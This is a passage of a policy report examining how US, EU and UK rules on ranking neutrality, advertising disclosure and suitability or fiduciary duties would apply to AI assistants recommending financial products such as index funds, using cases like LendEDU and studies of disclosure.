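The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending and bank accounts in the US, twice tried to write a neutrality rule for financial comparisons. Neither attempt was limited to firms with market power.

The first was an advisory opinion of February 2023 on websites that compare mortgages. The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA) of 1974 forbids anyone to pay or accept a fee for referring a customer to a mortgage lender or to related services. Comparison sites had generally regarded lenders' payments as advertising, which is legal. The CFPB argued that a site takes an illegal referral fee when three things are true:

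1. it uses or presents information about lenders in a way that is not neutral;
2. this steers the customer towards certain lenders, or otherwise influences the choice;
3. the site receives something of value at least partly for doing so.

A site that promised to rank lenders by their fit with the customer would meet all three conditions if it instead put the highest bidder on top or let lenders take turns in first place. The opinion required the site to follow the criteria it claimed to use, or at least not to sell departures from them, but did not require it to find the best mortgage.

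The second attempt, Circular 2024-01 of February 2024, covered comparison tools for credit cards, loans and other consumer products, and companies that collect customers' details to sell to lenders. It relied on the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, which bans "abusive" practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a person's reasonable reliance on a company to act in their interests. The CFPB reasoned that people rely on comparison tools in this way, so an operator that steers them towards whatever benefits it most can break the law. Labelling alone would not necessarily make this lawful.

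In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both documents along with 65 other pieces of guidance. This was part of a general retreat from guidance, and the CFPB did not rule that either reading was wrong. Paying for mortgage referrals is still illegal by statute, and a borrower can sue for three times the charge for the service involved. The statutory ban on abusive practices also remains, and state attorneys general can enforce it. A court could still adopt either of the CFPB's readings, but a company that sells places in a ranking of credit cards now runs much less risk of a federal case.

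These texts fit assistants better than the Google cases do because they are based on the user's trust. An assistant that asks about someone's debts and then recommends a card invites more reliance than a table on a website. But RESPA covers only mortgages, and a different regulator oversees investment funds, so neither text would have helped the user with $10,000.

### The case against search neutrality

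The idea of a legal duty to rank fairly had critics from the start. Foundem, a British comparison site that disappeared from Google's results in 2006, campaigned for "search neutrality" and later joined the Google Shopping case on the Commission's side. James Grimmelmann, an American law professor, responded to the campaign in a 2010 essay, *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*.

Grimmelmann examined the principles that advocates of search neutrality had proposed, including equality between websites, objectivity and the absence of bias, and argued that none yields a workable rule. A search engine exists to put some sites ahead of others, so treating all sites literally equally would make it useless. Relevance depends on what a particular person wants, which the engine has to guess, so there is no correct list against which to measure bias. Publishing the ranking method would help spammers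 more than users. He also thought that advocates were wrong to protect websites rather than users. No website has a right to visitors, and a comparison site may fall in the rankings because users searching for a product do not want another page of search results.

The European Commission's approach partly answers this, because one can tell that a company has exempted itself from its own criteria without knowing whether those criteria are good. Similarly, one can tell that a teacher has marked her own child's exam by a different scheme without agreeing on the best scheme. The CMA took up Grimmelmann's point about spammers and lets Google withhold details that would help people manipulate results.

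Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale argued in *Federal Search Commission?* (2008) that search engines have enough power over what people see to justify supervision, and that officials could examine a ranking method confidentially. An expert might find a line of code that raises the search engine's own services in the results, favoritism that no outsider could prove from the results page.

Grimmelmann offered a narrower standard in a later article, *Speech Engines* (2014), which compared a search engine to an adviser who owes its users loyalty. On this view, a company does wrong if it gives users results that it believes are worse for them, but not merely because someone else would have ranked the results differently. Because this standard judges a ranking against the company's own honest judgment, it avoids having to define a correct list, but it requires proof of what the company believed.

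His objection about relevance is strongest for products whose value depends on the person. Two travel insurance policies with different exclusions cannot be ranked correctly without knowing the traveller's medical history. The objection is weakest for the two index funds, where lower fees leave every investor better off. A duty of equal treatment will therefore be easiest to enforce for savings accounts, simple loans and index funds, which can be compared mostly on price.

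### What changes when there is one answer

The case against Google depended on its dominance in search, which Google did not dispute. No court or regulator has found that any assistant dominates a market for financial recommendations. The circumstances that made Google's conduct abusive are a rough guide to how a similar case against an assistant's maker would go.

Financial firms' dependence on AI assistants for customers looks modest so far. Yonder found few people using AI to shop for car insurance, so an insurer that assistants never mentioned could still reach most customers. A larger share used it for investments, which makes dependence there harder to dismiss. Firms also seem able to replace lost customers, since most users check an AI's suggestion elsewhere and can ask a competing assistant the same question in seconds. Regulators still tend to see assistants as challengers. In September,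 the CMA (2026) revised its plans for helping people choose a search provider on Android phones and in Chrome, and press reports said the choices would include AI assistants.

User behaviour supports the opposite conclusion. Google's users concentrated on three to five results, while an assistant may name a single product, and some users follow its suggestion. The argument about dependence could also change quickly, especially if people link their bank accounts to one assistant and find it tedious to repeat this with another. Mills expects that control of the AI layer between customers and providers may become a major source of market power.

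A single answer also removes the difference between demotion and exclusion. A biased search page still shows the rival further down, where a determined user can find it, but a fund that the assistant leaves out does not appear at all. The DMA defines "ranking" to include cases in which the service presents only one result, so an assistant could not escape Article 6(5) by arguing that it had produced no list.

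Ties are harder for an assistant to handle fairly than they are for a search page. Suppose three companies sell the same index fund at 0.05%. A search page can list all three, and their order matters little to the buyer. An assistant asked for one name has to choose, and if it always chooses its partner, that partner gets every customer, even though no user loses money. Naming all three would be fair, as would picking one at random each time. The CFPB condemned taking turns among providers, but random choice in a real tie is different because it overrides no criterion that matters to the customer.

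A language model may have no ranking criteria of the kind the rules assume. Google can describe the factors and policies behind its search results, and the UK rule will require it to publish enough for websites to spot discrimination. When a model names a fund in a sentence, its choice depends on a combination of its training, its instructions and the pages it has just read. The CMA acknowledges that ranking inside AI Overviews and AI Mode may work differently from ordinary ranking, but applies the rule to both. A regulator would probably have to judge a model by its results, swapping the providers' names and checking whether the recommendation changes, as the audits described earlier did with brands.

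### If the assistant's maker sells the dearer fund

Suppose the company behind the assistant sells the 0.75% fund itself. It needs no commission, because it keeps the user's fees, less the cost of running the fund. If it instructs the assistant to put its own fund first, it plainly breaks the duty of equal treatment. Whether it also breaks a law depends on which company it is and where the user lives.

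| Rule | Maker's own fund recommended | Partner's fund recommended |
|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | Unlawful only if the maker is dominant and the setting resembles Google's | Less clear, since the Google case concerned a company's own service |
| EU ranking rule | Breach if the Commission has designated the assistant | Probably a breach, because ranking conditions must be fair and non-discriminatory |
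| UK fair-ranking rule | Breach in Google's AI Mode, not in Gemini or ChatGPT | The same, unless the fund appears as a paid result |
| US rules on mortgages and abusive practices | Do not cover funds | Do not cover funds |

A careful company would avoid such a crude instruction. It could choose a criterion that its own fund happens to win and apply it to every provider. One example is how quickly the user can open an account without leaving the chat. Speed is a real convenience, and a regulator relying on the plain meaning of "objective" might accept the criterion. The assistant would then recommend the more expensive fund under a rule that treats every provider alike, costing the user about $3,900 to save perhaps 20 minutes.

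The assistant's maker could also follow the model of Google's shopping auction and let all fund providers, its own included, bid for the recommendation on the same terms. No provider could complain of discrimination. But the more expensive fund would usually win, because higher fees give its provider more money to bid with. The auction would be fair to providers, but it would steer users to the worse product more reliably than a clumsy preference for the maker's own fund would.

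The remedies that the Commission has offered Google work better. If the maker gives both funds the same prominence, or stops promoting its own, the user at least sees the cheaper fund. The experiment with two funds by Greubel and colleagues gives a rough idea of what this is worth. Applied to the $3,945 gap in the running case, the rates at which their investors picked the worse fund (65.6%, 36.3% and 12.8% respectively) imply an average loss per user of:

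- $2,588 if the assistant pushes the dearer fund
- $1,432 if it favours neither
- $505 if it recommends the cheaper one

The stakes in that experiment were tiny and its fees more confusing, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. On these figures, ending the favouritism would save the average user about $1,160. A recommendation in the user's interest would save another $930, but no equal-treatment rule requires the company to make one.

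## Disclosing commercial arrangements

A duty to disclose leaves a company much freer than a duty of equal treatment. The company may take money from the provider of a more expensive fund, and even list that fund first, as long as the user knows about the payment. American and European rules already require such disclosure for search results and advertisements, although they were not written with conversations in mind. It is less clear that disclosure helps, because it can only work if people who learn of a payment trust the recommendation less, and by about the right amount. Experiments going back 20 years give mixed evidence that they do.

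### Paid results and endorsements in the US

The United States has no federal statute on advertising in chatbot answers. The FTC relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices, and publishes guidance on how it interprets that ban. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company that ignores it risks a case under Section 5.

FTC staff wrote to search engines in 2002 asking them to label paid results clearly, and again in June 2013 because the labels had become fainter. The second letter cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers did not recognise the top advertisements as different from other results and thought the shaded background behind them was white. The staff asked for visible shading or a border, and for a text label where people start reading. They also asked any search engine that reads out its results, much as a voice assistant does,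 to speak the disclosure at a volume and pace an ordinary listener can follow.

The FTC said in a 2015 policy statement that an advertisement is deceptive if people cannot recognise it as one and it leads them to think the message is independent or impartial. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that companies must label every advertisement in a model's answer.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, cover more than advertisements. An endorsement is a message that people are likely to take as the opinion of someone other than the seller. According to Perkins Coie's *LendEDU Agrees to Settle FTC Charges Alleging Deceptive Advertising Practices*, the endorser must clearly disclose any "material connection" to the seller. This is a connection, such as a payment, a job or a business relationship, that people would not expect and that would change how much weight they give the endorsement.

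Nobody has tested in court whether a chatbot's recommendation is an endorsement. The FTC wrote the guides with people and organisations in mind. But an assistant that calls a product "my pick", as ChatGPT often does, encourages people to take the recommendation as an opinion, and a company stands behind it. FTC staff came close to this view in a May 2023 blog post, arguing that people should know when an AI product steers them to a provider because of a commercial relationship. A staff post carries even less legal weight than the guides.

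### LendEDU

LendEDU, a website that compares student loans, personal loans, credit cards and insurance, is the clearest example of how these rules apply to financial recommendations. It published rate tables, star ratings and numbered rankings of lenders, and told readers that its ratings were "completely objective and not influenced by compensation in any way".

According to the FTC, LendEDU sold places in its lender rankings. After a student loan refinancing company slipped from first place to third, LendEDU's chief executive, Nathaniel Matherson, offered to restore it to first for $9.50 per click. *FTC Finalizes Settlement in LendEDU Case Related to Deceptive Rankings*, which quotes the FTC's complaint, reports that they agreed on $8.50. LendEDU later asked for about $16 to keep the company in first place, explaining that "we need to justify the move from a business perspective", and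 got $15. Another lender paid $16 per click under a contract promising it a place "[n]o lower than position 3". After a lender that had held second place for months refused to pay more, LendEDU dropped it to fifth or lower.

Until mid-2016, LendEDU told readers nothing about these payments. It then added fine print at the bottom of its pages stating that it might receive compensation from advertisers. In about March 2019, after learning of the FTC's investigation, it listed the companies that "may provide compensation". The FTC alleged that LendEDU put both notices where people were unlikely to see them. Both were also vague, and neither disclosed that payment decided which lenders came first.

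LendEDU's other deceptions helped to make the rankings believable. Of its 126 reviews on Trustpilot, 111 were five-star reviews from employees, their relatives, friends or other associates. Its home page carried testimonials from customers who did not exist. LendEDU also ran The Student Loan Report, a news site that appeared to be independent. The *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* quoted the site's expert, Drew Cloud, whom LendEDU had invented.

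The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously in February 2020 to bring the complaint and accept a settlement, which the FTC finalised after public comment. The settlement required LendEDU and three of its officers to pay $350,000, stop misrepresenting their objectivity, and disclose both how payment influenced their content and any material connection to the companies on the site (FTC, *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment*, 2020). The order runs for 20 years, with a maximum penalty of $43,280 per violation. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

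The $350,000 that LendEDU paid equals the price of about 23,000 clicks at $15 each, so a busy comparison site could treat such a sum as a cost of doing business. Under the order, a site may still sell first place if it discloses this and does not call itself objective. A company that promised independent answers from its AI assistant while selling places in them would face much the same case as LendEDU. A company that made no such promise and disclosed the payments would probably be safe.

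According to Mondaq, LendEDU's paid ranking also appeared in Google's results as a featured snippet, an unpaid box that answers a question directly. A reader who saw only the snippet had no reason to suspect that the ranking was paid for. An assistant that searches the web can pick up a paid ranking in the same way. Its maker would then have no commercial arrangement of its own to disclose, and the user might never see any notice on the original page.

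### The EU ban on hidden payment for rank

An annex to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority need not show that anyone was misled. Point 11a, which has applied since May 2022, bans giving search results in answer to a consumer's query without clearly disclosing paid advertising or "payment specifically for achieving higher ranking". The ban covers goods and services, including financial services. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses. If an assistant names a fund first, or names only that fund, this would seem to count as ranking it. No court appears to have decided whether an assistant's answer counts as a search result.

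The word "specifically" limits the ban. The legislators explained that it covers indirect payments, such as a higher commission per sale in return for a better position. It does not cover listing fees, subscriptions and other payments for general services, unless their purpose is a higher rank. Suppose five of 40 fund providers pay to connect to an assistant, which then ranks those five fairly. Point 11a probably does not apply, because the fee paid for inclusion rather than rank, even though the other 35 providers were left out of the answer. Intuit's contract with OpenAI would also fall outside it, unless someone could show that the contract bought prominence for Credit Karma. The American concept of a material connection fits that case better, because it covers relationships as well as payments for rank.

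### What the designation of ChatGPT adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts transparency duties on online services and much heavier ones on the largest. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had previously been in this category, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The added duties do not apply yet, because OpenAI has four months from notification, until the end of December, to comply.

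From then on, OpenAI must do several things that bear on financial recommendations:

- assess every year the serious risks its service creates, and reduce them;
- pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it has met its duties under the DSA;
- publish a searchable archive of its advertisements, with the advertiser, the payer, the targeting and the number of people reached, and keep each entry for a year after the advertisement last ran;
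- give approved researchers data for studying those risks.

Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that OpenAI must also assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A tool for applying for a credit card inside a chat might be such a feature, if OpenAI brought it to Europe. The DSA does not mention biased financial advice, but the risks it lists include harm to consumer protection, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read as covering online purchases.

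These duties reveal much more about advertisements than about their effect on answers. The archive will let anyone see that a broker advertised to people asking about retirement savings, but not whether the assistant would have named a different fund without the advertisement. An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could make that comparison, but outsiders cannot. Because the auditor checks whether OpenAI has met its duties under the DSA, the comparison is likely only if OpenAI's own risk assessment treats steering users toward advertised products as a risk, or if the Commission insists on it.

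It is also unclear which conversations the designation covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers from what the model learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite a 2025 estimate that it searched the web for 46% of queries. Someone who asks which index fund to buy may therefore get an answer based on a web search one day and one based only on training the next. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it is one.

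Another gap concerns the labels that users see. Article 26 of the DSA requires each advertisement to show, in real time, that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and why this person is seeing it. But the article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to "providers of online platforms", which the DSA defines as services that spread their users' content to the public. Article 27, which requires services to explain how their recommender systems choose what to show, also applies to platforms. By contrast, the duty to keep an archive explicitly covers search engines.

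PPC Land treats Article 26 as applying to ChatGPT, but the article's wording covers ChatGPT only if it is a platform as well as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is a hybrid, partly because users can build and share customised versions called custom GPTs. Their argument matters more for labels than for the heavier duties. Article 26 has no threshold of 45 million users, so its labelling rule binds a platform even if it is not a very large one. If the argument fails, people in the EU must rely for labels on point 11a and general consumer law, neither of which requires an explanation of why a particular person saw an advertisement.

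Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, describe how the DSA adds to existing privacy law on advertising, including limits on profiling. Article 26 bans platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people on sensitive categories such as health, religion and political opinion, but these categories do not include financial data such as a credit card balance.

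Very large services must also offer a version of their recommender system that does not use profiling, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). Without profiling, an assistant could not use someone's debts to sell them a loan, but it also could not recognize that they should pay off those debts before buying a fund.

Enforcement has been slow. PPC Land reports that the Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risk of illegal products. In Germany, researchers had withdrawn six of their eight applications for data by the end of 2025.

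| Arrangement | FTC guidance | EU point 11a | DSA archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement below the answer | Label it | Label it | Include it |
| Payment for putting a fund first | Disclose it | Disclose it | Include it if it counts as an advertisement |
| Fee to connect to the assistant, with fair ranking afterwards | Disclose it if it would affect users' trust | Probably nothing | Nothing |
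| Large general contract with a partner | Probably disclose it | Nothing, unless it buys rank | Nothing |
| Unpaid gaps in the list of providers | Disclose them if silence would mislead | Nothing | Nothing |

### Whether people notice

A label helps only people who notice and understand it. In *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2018), Lewandowski and colleagues showed pages of Google results to a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users. Only about 1% correctly marked every advertisement and every unpaid result. Those who could not tell them apart chose advertisements about twice as often as those who could.

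Advertisements inside a chatbot's sentences are harder still to spot. A 2024 study by Zelch and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that people had difficulty recognising advertisements that a model had blended into its answers. *Ads that Talk Back* reports an experiment with 179 people whose chatbot worked product advertisements into its replies. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and rated the replies with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they called the chatbot manipulative and less trustworthy. People can object to hidden advertising only if they find out about it, and most participants in the eBook experiment described earlier did not, even with labels.

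Xu and colleagues also surveyed 48 people in April 2025. Advertisements in a model's answers were acceptable to 4.2% and unacceptable to 64.6%. The sample is so small that it supports little beyond the conclusion that more people object to such advertisements than accept them.

An advertising label can also be lost before the user sees it. When an assistant fetches offers from another company's server, the label arrives as text for the model, which may leave it out of the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues found that 64.9% of advertising links on such servers hid their destination. Each tool also gave the same limited disclosure whatever the user asked. Advertisements in a separate data field carried an average of 3.0 of the five disclosure elements, compared with 1.2 for those marked in running text. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a standard field for every paid item, containing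 the advertiser, the reason for showing the item, the commercial relationship and the destination of the link. The app would display this information itself, whatever the model wrote. This is the most practical proposal so far for disclosure in a conversation, though it depends on each server's operator filling in the field honestly.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the best-known warning about what can happen when people do notice a disclosure. They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. Each estimator saw the jar briefly from a few feet away, then received written advice from another student who had examined it up close. Estimators earned more when their estimates were accurate, as did some advisers. Other advisers earned more when the estimates were high.

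| What the adviser earned more for | Adviser's average suggestion | Estimator's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high estimate, without telling the estimator | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high estimate, with disclosure | about $24 | about $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, more than the extra discount, so with disclosure advisers earned more and estimators earned less. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows about the conflict.

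The second explanation probably does not apply to a language model, which does not need an excuse, but the first could apply through the company that runs it. Suppose a "sponsored" label reduces sales, and the company then tests different wordings and keeps whichever sells most. The wording will tend to become more persuasive until it recovers some of the lost sales, even if nobody intended this. No published experiment appears to have tested for this effect in an AI assistant.

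Disclosure can also put pressure on the customer. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet were more likely to follow it. Refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt, or denied the adviser a payment that both now knew about. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could choose in private. Someone alone with a chatbot already has that privacy, but the effect of who makes the disclosure is still a reason for the app to show the notice in a separate box instead of in the assistant's friendly voice.

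James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo, economists at the FTC, found a different problem in 2004. The federal housing department had proposed requiring mortgage brokers to disclose what lenders paid them. Lacko and Pappalardo showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two loans, one from a broker and one directly from a lender, and asked which was cheaper. About nine in ten people who saw no disclosure answered correctly, compared with between six and seven in ten of those who saw the broker's pay. Some rejected a cheaper loan because the broker disclosed a payment. A direct lender can earn as much from a loan, but the proposal did not require it to disclose that profit.

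Sellers can get around a disclosure rule that covers only some products or payments. In field experiments with life insurance agents in India, published in 2017, Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar found that agents mostly recommended products that paid them well and served the customer badly. When the authorities required agents to disclose commissions on one type of policy, agents shifted to recommending other high-commission products that had no such requirement. An assistant's maker could respond similarly to a rule on referral fees by collecting the money through connection charges or a large annual contract instead.

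### Where disclosure has helped

These results come mostly from advisers who could not avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose conflicts, or could choose to, more of them turned down the conflicting payment, and their clients got better advice. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure also reduced bias when clients could punish an adviser afterwards.

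The experiment by Sah and Loewenstein may be a better guide than the coin-jar experiment to how disclosure would affect AI companies, because a company can refuse a referral fee. LendEDU could not have sold first place in its ranking for $15 a click while printing that price beside the lender's name, because readers would have stopped believing the ranking. In such a case, disclosure helps by embarrassing the seller, so each reader does not have to calculate how much to discount the ranking. However, enough people, including journalists and competitors, must see the disclosure.

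Telling people what a product costs has a better record than telling them what the adviser earns. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse worked with a US payday lending chain to give some borrowers printed information about their loans at the counter. Borrowers who saw how the fees add up in dollars over several months, next to the cost of the same debt on a credit card, borrowed about 11% less over the following four months.

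The commission model described earlier suggests why cost information works better. In that model, a wary customer who knows about the commission pays less for the product but still follows the advice. The customer needs to learn something about the products to choose differently.

Even when people are told what products cost, they may not choose the cheapest. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian (2010) ran an experiment very similar to this report's running case. Participants divided $10,000 among four funds tracking the S&P 500 and earned money according to the funds' later returns. The overwhelming majority did not choose the cheapest fund. When the researchers gave them a single sheet listing the fees, they paid less in fees, but most still did not choose the cheapest fund. Many relied on each fund's returns since it began, which differed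 only because the funds had started in different years.

### A label for the two funds

A usable disclosure in a conversation would need to give the user four things: who pays, what the payment is for, which providers the assistant left out, and what following the recommendation would cost. Suppose the provider of the dearer fund, B, pays the assistant's maker a fee of $60 for each new account, and the assistant can reach five of the 40 providers. The app could show this directly above the recommendation:

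An assistant comparing two index funds could disclose its commercial arrangements like this: "Fund A charges 0.05% a year and Fund B charges 0.75%. Both track the same index. On $10,000 over 20 years, B would cost you about $3,900 more if the index grows by 6% a year. Fund B's provider pays us $60 if you open an account. Fund A's provider pays us nothing. We compared 5 of about 40 providers that sell a fund like this. You can tap here to see the rest."

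The draft disclosure is more specific than any in the chatbot experiments. It names the fund that pays and gives the difference in fees in dollars, as Bertrand and Morse did. Greubel and colleagues never told investors which fund earned the bank its bonus, and the eBook labels marked the sponsored titles without explaining why another book might be better. The results from Choi, Laibson and Madrian suggest that some people would pick Fund B even after reading the disclosure.

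Where the label appears matters as much as its wording. When the eBook researchers revealed the promoted titles after people had chosen, few changed their minds. LendEDU put its first notice at the foot of its pages, where readers were unlikely to see it. The label should therefore come before the recommendation and appear again before an application form, because by then the user may have asked many other questions. Repeating it under every answer would teach people to skip it.

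The draft looks weaker if the provider of the cheaper fund, Fund A, pays the $60 and the assistant correctly recommends that fund. Some users would see a payment listed for Fund A and none for Fund B, and would choose B to be safe, as some of Lacko and Pappalardo's borrowers did. If the label drove away 20 users in 100, roughly what happened with the mortgages, the average loss would be about $790 per user. In the original version, where the paid fund is the worse one, a label as effective as those on the eBooks would steer 5.7 users in 100 away from it, saving an average of about $225 per user.

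On these numbers, labels would do users more good than harm only if the paid product were the worse one in at least 78% of cases. That threshold is very rough, because it combines results for mortgages and novels, and the effect of the eBook labels could have been chance. It also leaves out what may be the largest benefit of labels, which is that some companies would refuse the payment rather than print the label. Listing costs first and stating the payment for every fund, including "nothing", should reduce the harm, though the borrowers in Lacko and Pappalardo's study could also see the costs.

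If Article 26 of the DSA applies, the draft does not satisfy it, because it does not explain why this user is seeing a paid recommendation. Adding "because you asked about index funds" would probably be enough. None of the rules in the table clearly requires the line about the missing providers, but that line may be the most useful one for a user whose best option is one of those providers.

The label takes about half a minute to read aloud. A voice assistant could shorten it to "We get $60 if you pick Fund B, which costs you about $3,900 more than Fund A", which takes seven seconds but leaves out the information about missing providers. For travel insurance or a variable-rate loan, no single figure could show the customer's extra cost as the $3,900 does. Without such a figure, the label would mostly describe the company's income, and that kind of disclosure has the worse record.

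A company that accepted the full wording would be advising users against its own sponsor, so the sponsor would have no reason to pay. In practice, a company would want to choose its own words, probably "we may earn a commission from some providers", which is close to the sentence LendEDU put at the bottom of its pages in 2016.

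## Suitability and loyalty: the standards that bind advisers

A company can disclose that Fund B's provider pays it $60 for each new account and still recommend Fund B. The suitability and loyalty standards that bind licensed advisers go further because they govern the recommendation itself. Whether any of them already binds the maker of a general-purpose assistant is a separate legal question, but they are useful either way because regulators have spent decades working out what someone who recommends a fund must ask, know and refuse.

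### The three suitability tests

American law distinguishes brokers, who carry out trades and often earn a commission on each sale, from investment advisers, who charge for advice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, oversees both. Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes rules under the SEC's supervision.

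FINRA's *2111. Suitability* contains three tests:

- **Reasonable basis:** the broker must understand the product well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors. Recommending something the broker does not understand breaks the rule.
- **Customer-specific:** the broker must have good reason to believe that the product suits this customer, given details such as age, debts, tax status, experience and tolerance for risk.
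- **Quantitative:** a series of trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each one looks sensible.

The quantitative test exists because a broker who earns money on every trade can drain an account just by recommending many trades. Suppose trades cost $50 each and a broker recommends 40 of them in a year to a customer with $10,000. The costs come to $2,000, so the investments must gain 20% before the customer earns anything.

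A broker who skips an item in the customer's profile must document specifically why it does not matter in that case, and cannot disclaim the duty. The rule does not cover general information, such as an explanation of diversification, unless it comes with a recommendation of a particular investment.

### Regulation Best Interest

Since 30 June 2020 a stricter rule, Regulation Best Interest, has governed brokers' recommendations to individuals. FINRA's suitability rule now covers only what the newer one leaves out, mainly recommendations to institutions. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a guide for small firms, explains that a broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and must not put its own interest first. The rule divides this into four obligations:

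- **Disclosure:** tell the customer in writing about fees, conflicts of interest and any important limits on the products the broker can recommend.
- **Care:** understand the risks, rewards and costs, and have good reason to believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest.
- **Conflict of interest:** adopt written policies that disclose or eliminate the firm's conflicts and reduce the incentives of individual brokers to put themselves first. Sales contests and bonuses for selling specific securities within a limited period have to go.
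- **Compliance:** maintain the policies, training and checks that make the other three work.

FINRA's reasonable-basis test refers only to risks and rewards. The care obligation adds costs, which are the only difference between the two funds in the running case. The cheapest product is not automatically right under either standard, and a broker who recommended a fund on cost alone would also break the rule.

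Regulation Best Interest has two limits that matter for assistants. A broker has no duty to monitor an account unless it agrees to. It also has to consider only the reasonable alternatives its own firm offers, so a cheaper fund elsewhere does not make a recommendation unlawful.

### The investment adviser's duties

Investment advisers are fiduciaries under federal law. The leading case is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The company sent a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960 it bought shares, recommended them as long-term investments, and sold its own holding at a profit soon after the price rose. The Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could stop this as fraud without proving that the company intended harm or that any subscriber lost money. The recommendations may have been good, just as a fund may be the cheaper choice even when its provider secretly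 pays for the recommendation, but subscribers could not judge them without knowing about the trades.

According to the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser's fiduciary duty combines care and loyalty. Care means giving advice in the client's best interest, getting good overall terms when arranging trades, and monitoring the client's investments as far as the relationship warrants. An adviser paid a yearly percentage of a client's savings has to keep monitoring them, while one who sells a single financial plan probably does not. Loyalty means the adviser must either eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

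A client can agree that the adviser may earn money from Fund B's provider, but the adviser still has to recommend what is best for the client. They can limit the adviser's job by contract, for example to advice on one account, but they cannot waive the duty altogether. The SEC also considers it inadequate to say that an adviser "may" have a conflict when the conflict already exists. LendEDU's notice that companies "may provide compensation" would have failed on that ground too.

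The interpretation applies equally to robo-advisers, automated services that choose and manage portfolios. An adviser is therefore not exempt from a fiduciary standard merely because it is software.

Armstrong Teasdale's *SIFMA Evolving Standards of Care Outline* (2024) describes SEC staff bulletins concluding that the standards for brokers and advisers generally produce "substantially similar results". The standards still differ on the duty to monitor.

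### European and British rules

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) has applied since January 2018. A firm that advises on investments must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, ability to bear losses, objectives and tolerance for risk. Without that information, it may not make a recommendation. It must also check whether an equivalent product would meet the client's needs with lower costs or less complexity, and explain in writing how the advice fits the client. Before recommending a switch, it must show that the benefits exceed the costs, the same calculation as for the exit fee in the running case. Under the directive's detailed rules, the firm remains responsible when software produces the recommendation.

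MiFID II's rules on inducements depend on whether an adviser claims to be independent. Advisers who do must assess a sufficient range of products from different providers and may not keep commissions from them. Other advisers may keep a commission if they disclose it, it improves the service, and it does not compromise their duty to act in the client's interest. The European Commission considered banning commissions more widely but left a full ban out of the reforms it proposed in 2023.

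The UK kept most of these rules after leaving the EU, and it is stricter about commission. Since the end of 2012, an adviser who makes a personal recommendation of a retail investment product has had to charge the client instead of taking commission from the provider. This applies even to advisers who cover a limited range of products, who must label their advice "restricted".

The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, also applies to firms that do not give advice. It requires authorised firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help retail customers pursue their financial objectives. Firms must also check that a product's price is reasonable for what the customer gets. The FCA has said that the Duty does not make every firm a fiduciary, so a bank may still promote its own savings account over a competitor's.

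### The two funds under each standard

Suppose a licensed firm that advises the user with $10,000 can earn $60 from the provider of the dearer fund.

| Standard | May the firm recommend the dearer fund? | May it keep the $60? |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA suitability | Possibly, since both funds carry the same market risk | Yes |
| Regulation Best Interest | Not if it also offers the cheaper fund | Yes, if it discloses the payment and manages the conflict |
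| US investment adviser's fiduciary duty | No, even if the client accepts the conflict | Yes, with full disclosure and informed consent |
| MiFID II, adviser not independent | Not if it also offers the cheaper fund | Only if the payment improves the service and the firm discloses it |
| MiFID II, independent adviser | Almost certainly not, since it must look across providers | No |
| UK adviser | Not if the cheaper fund is within the range it covers | No |

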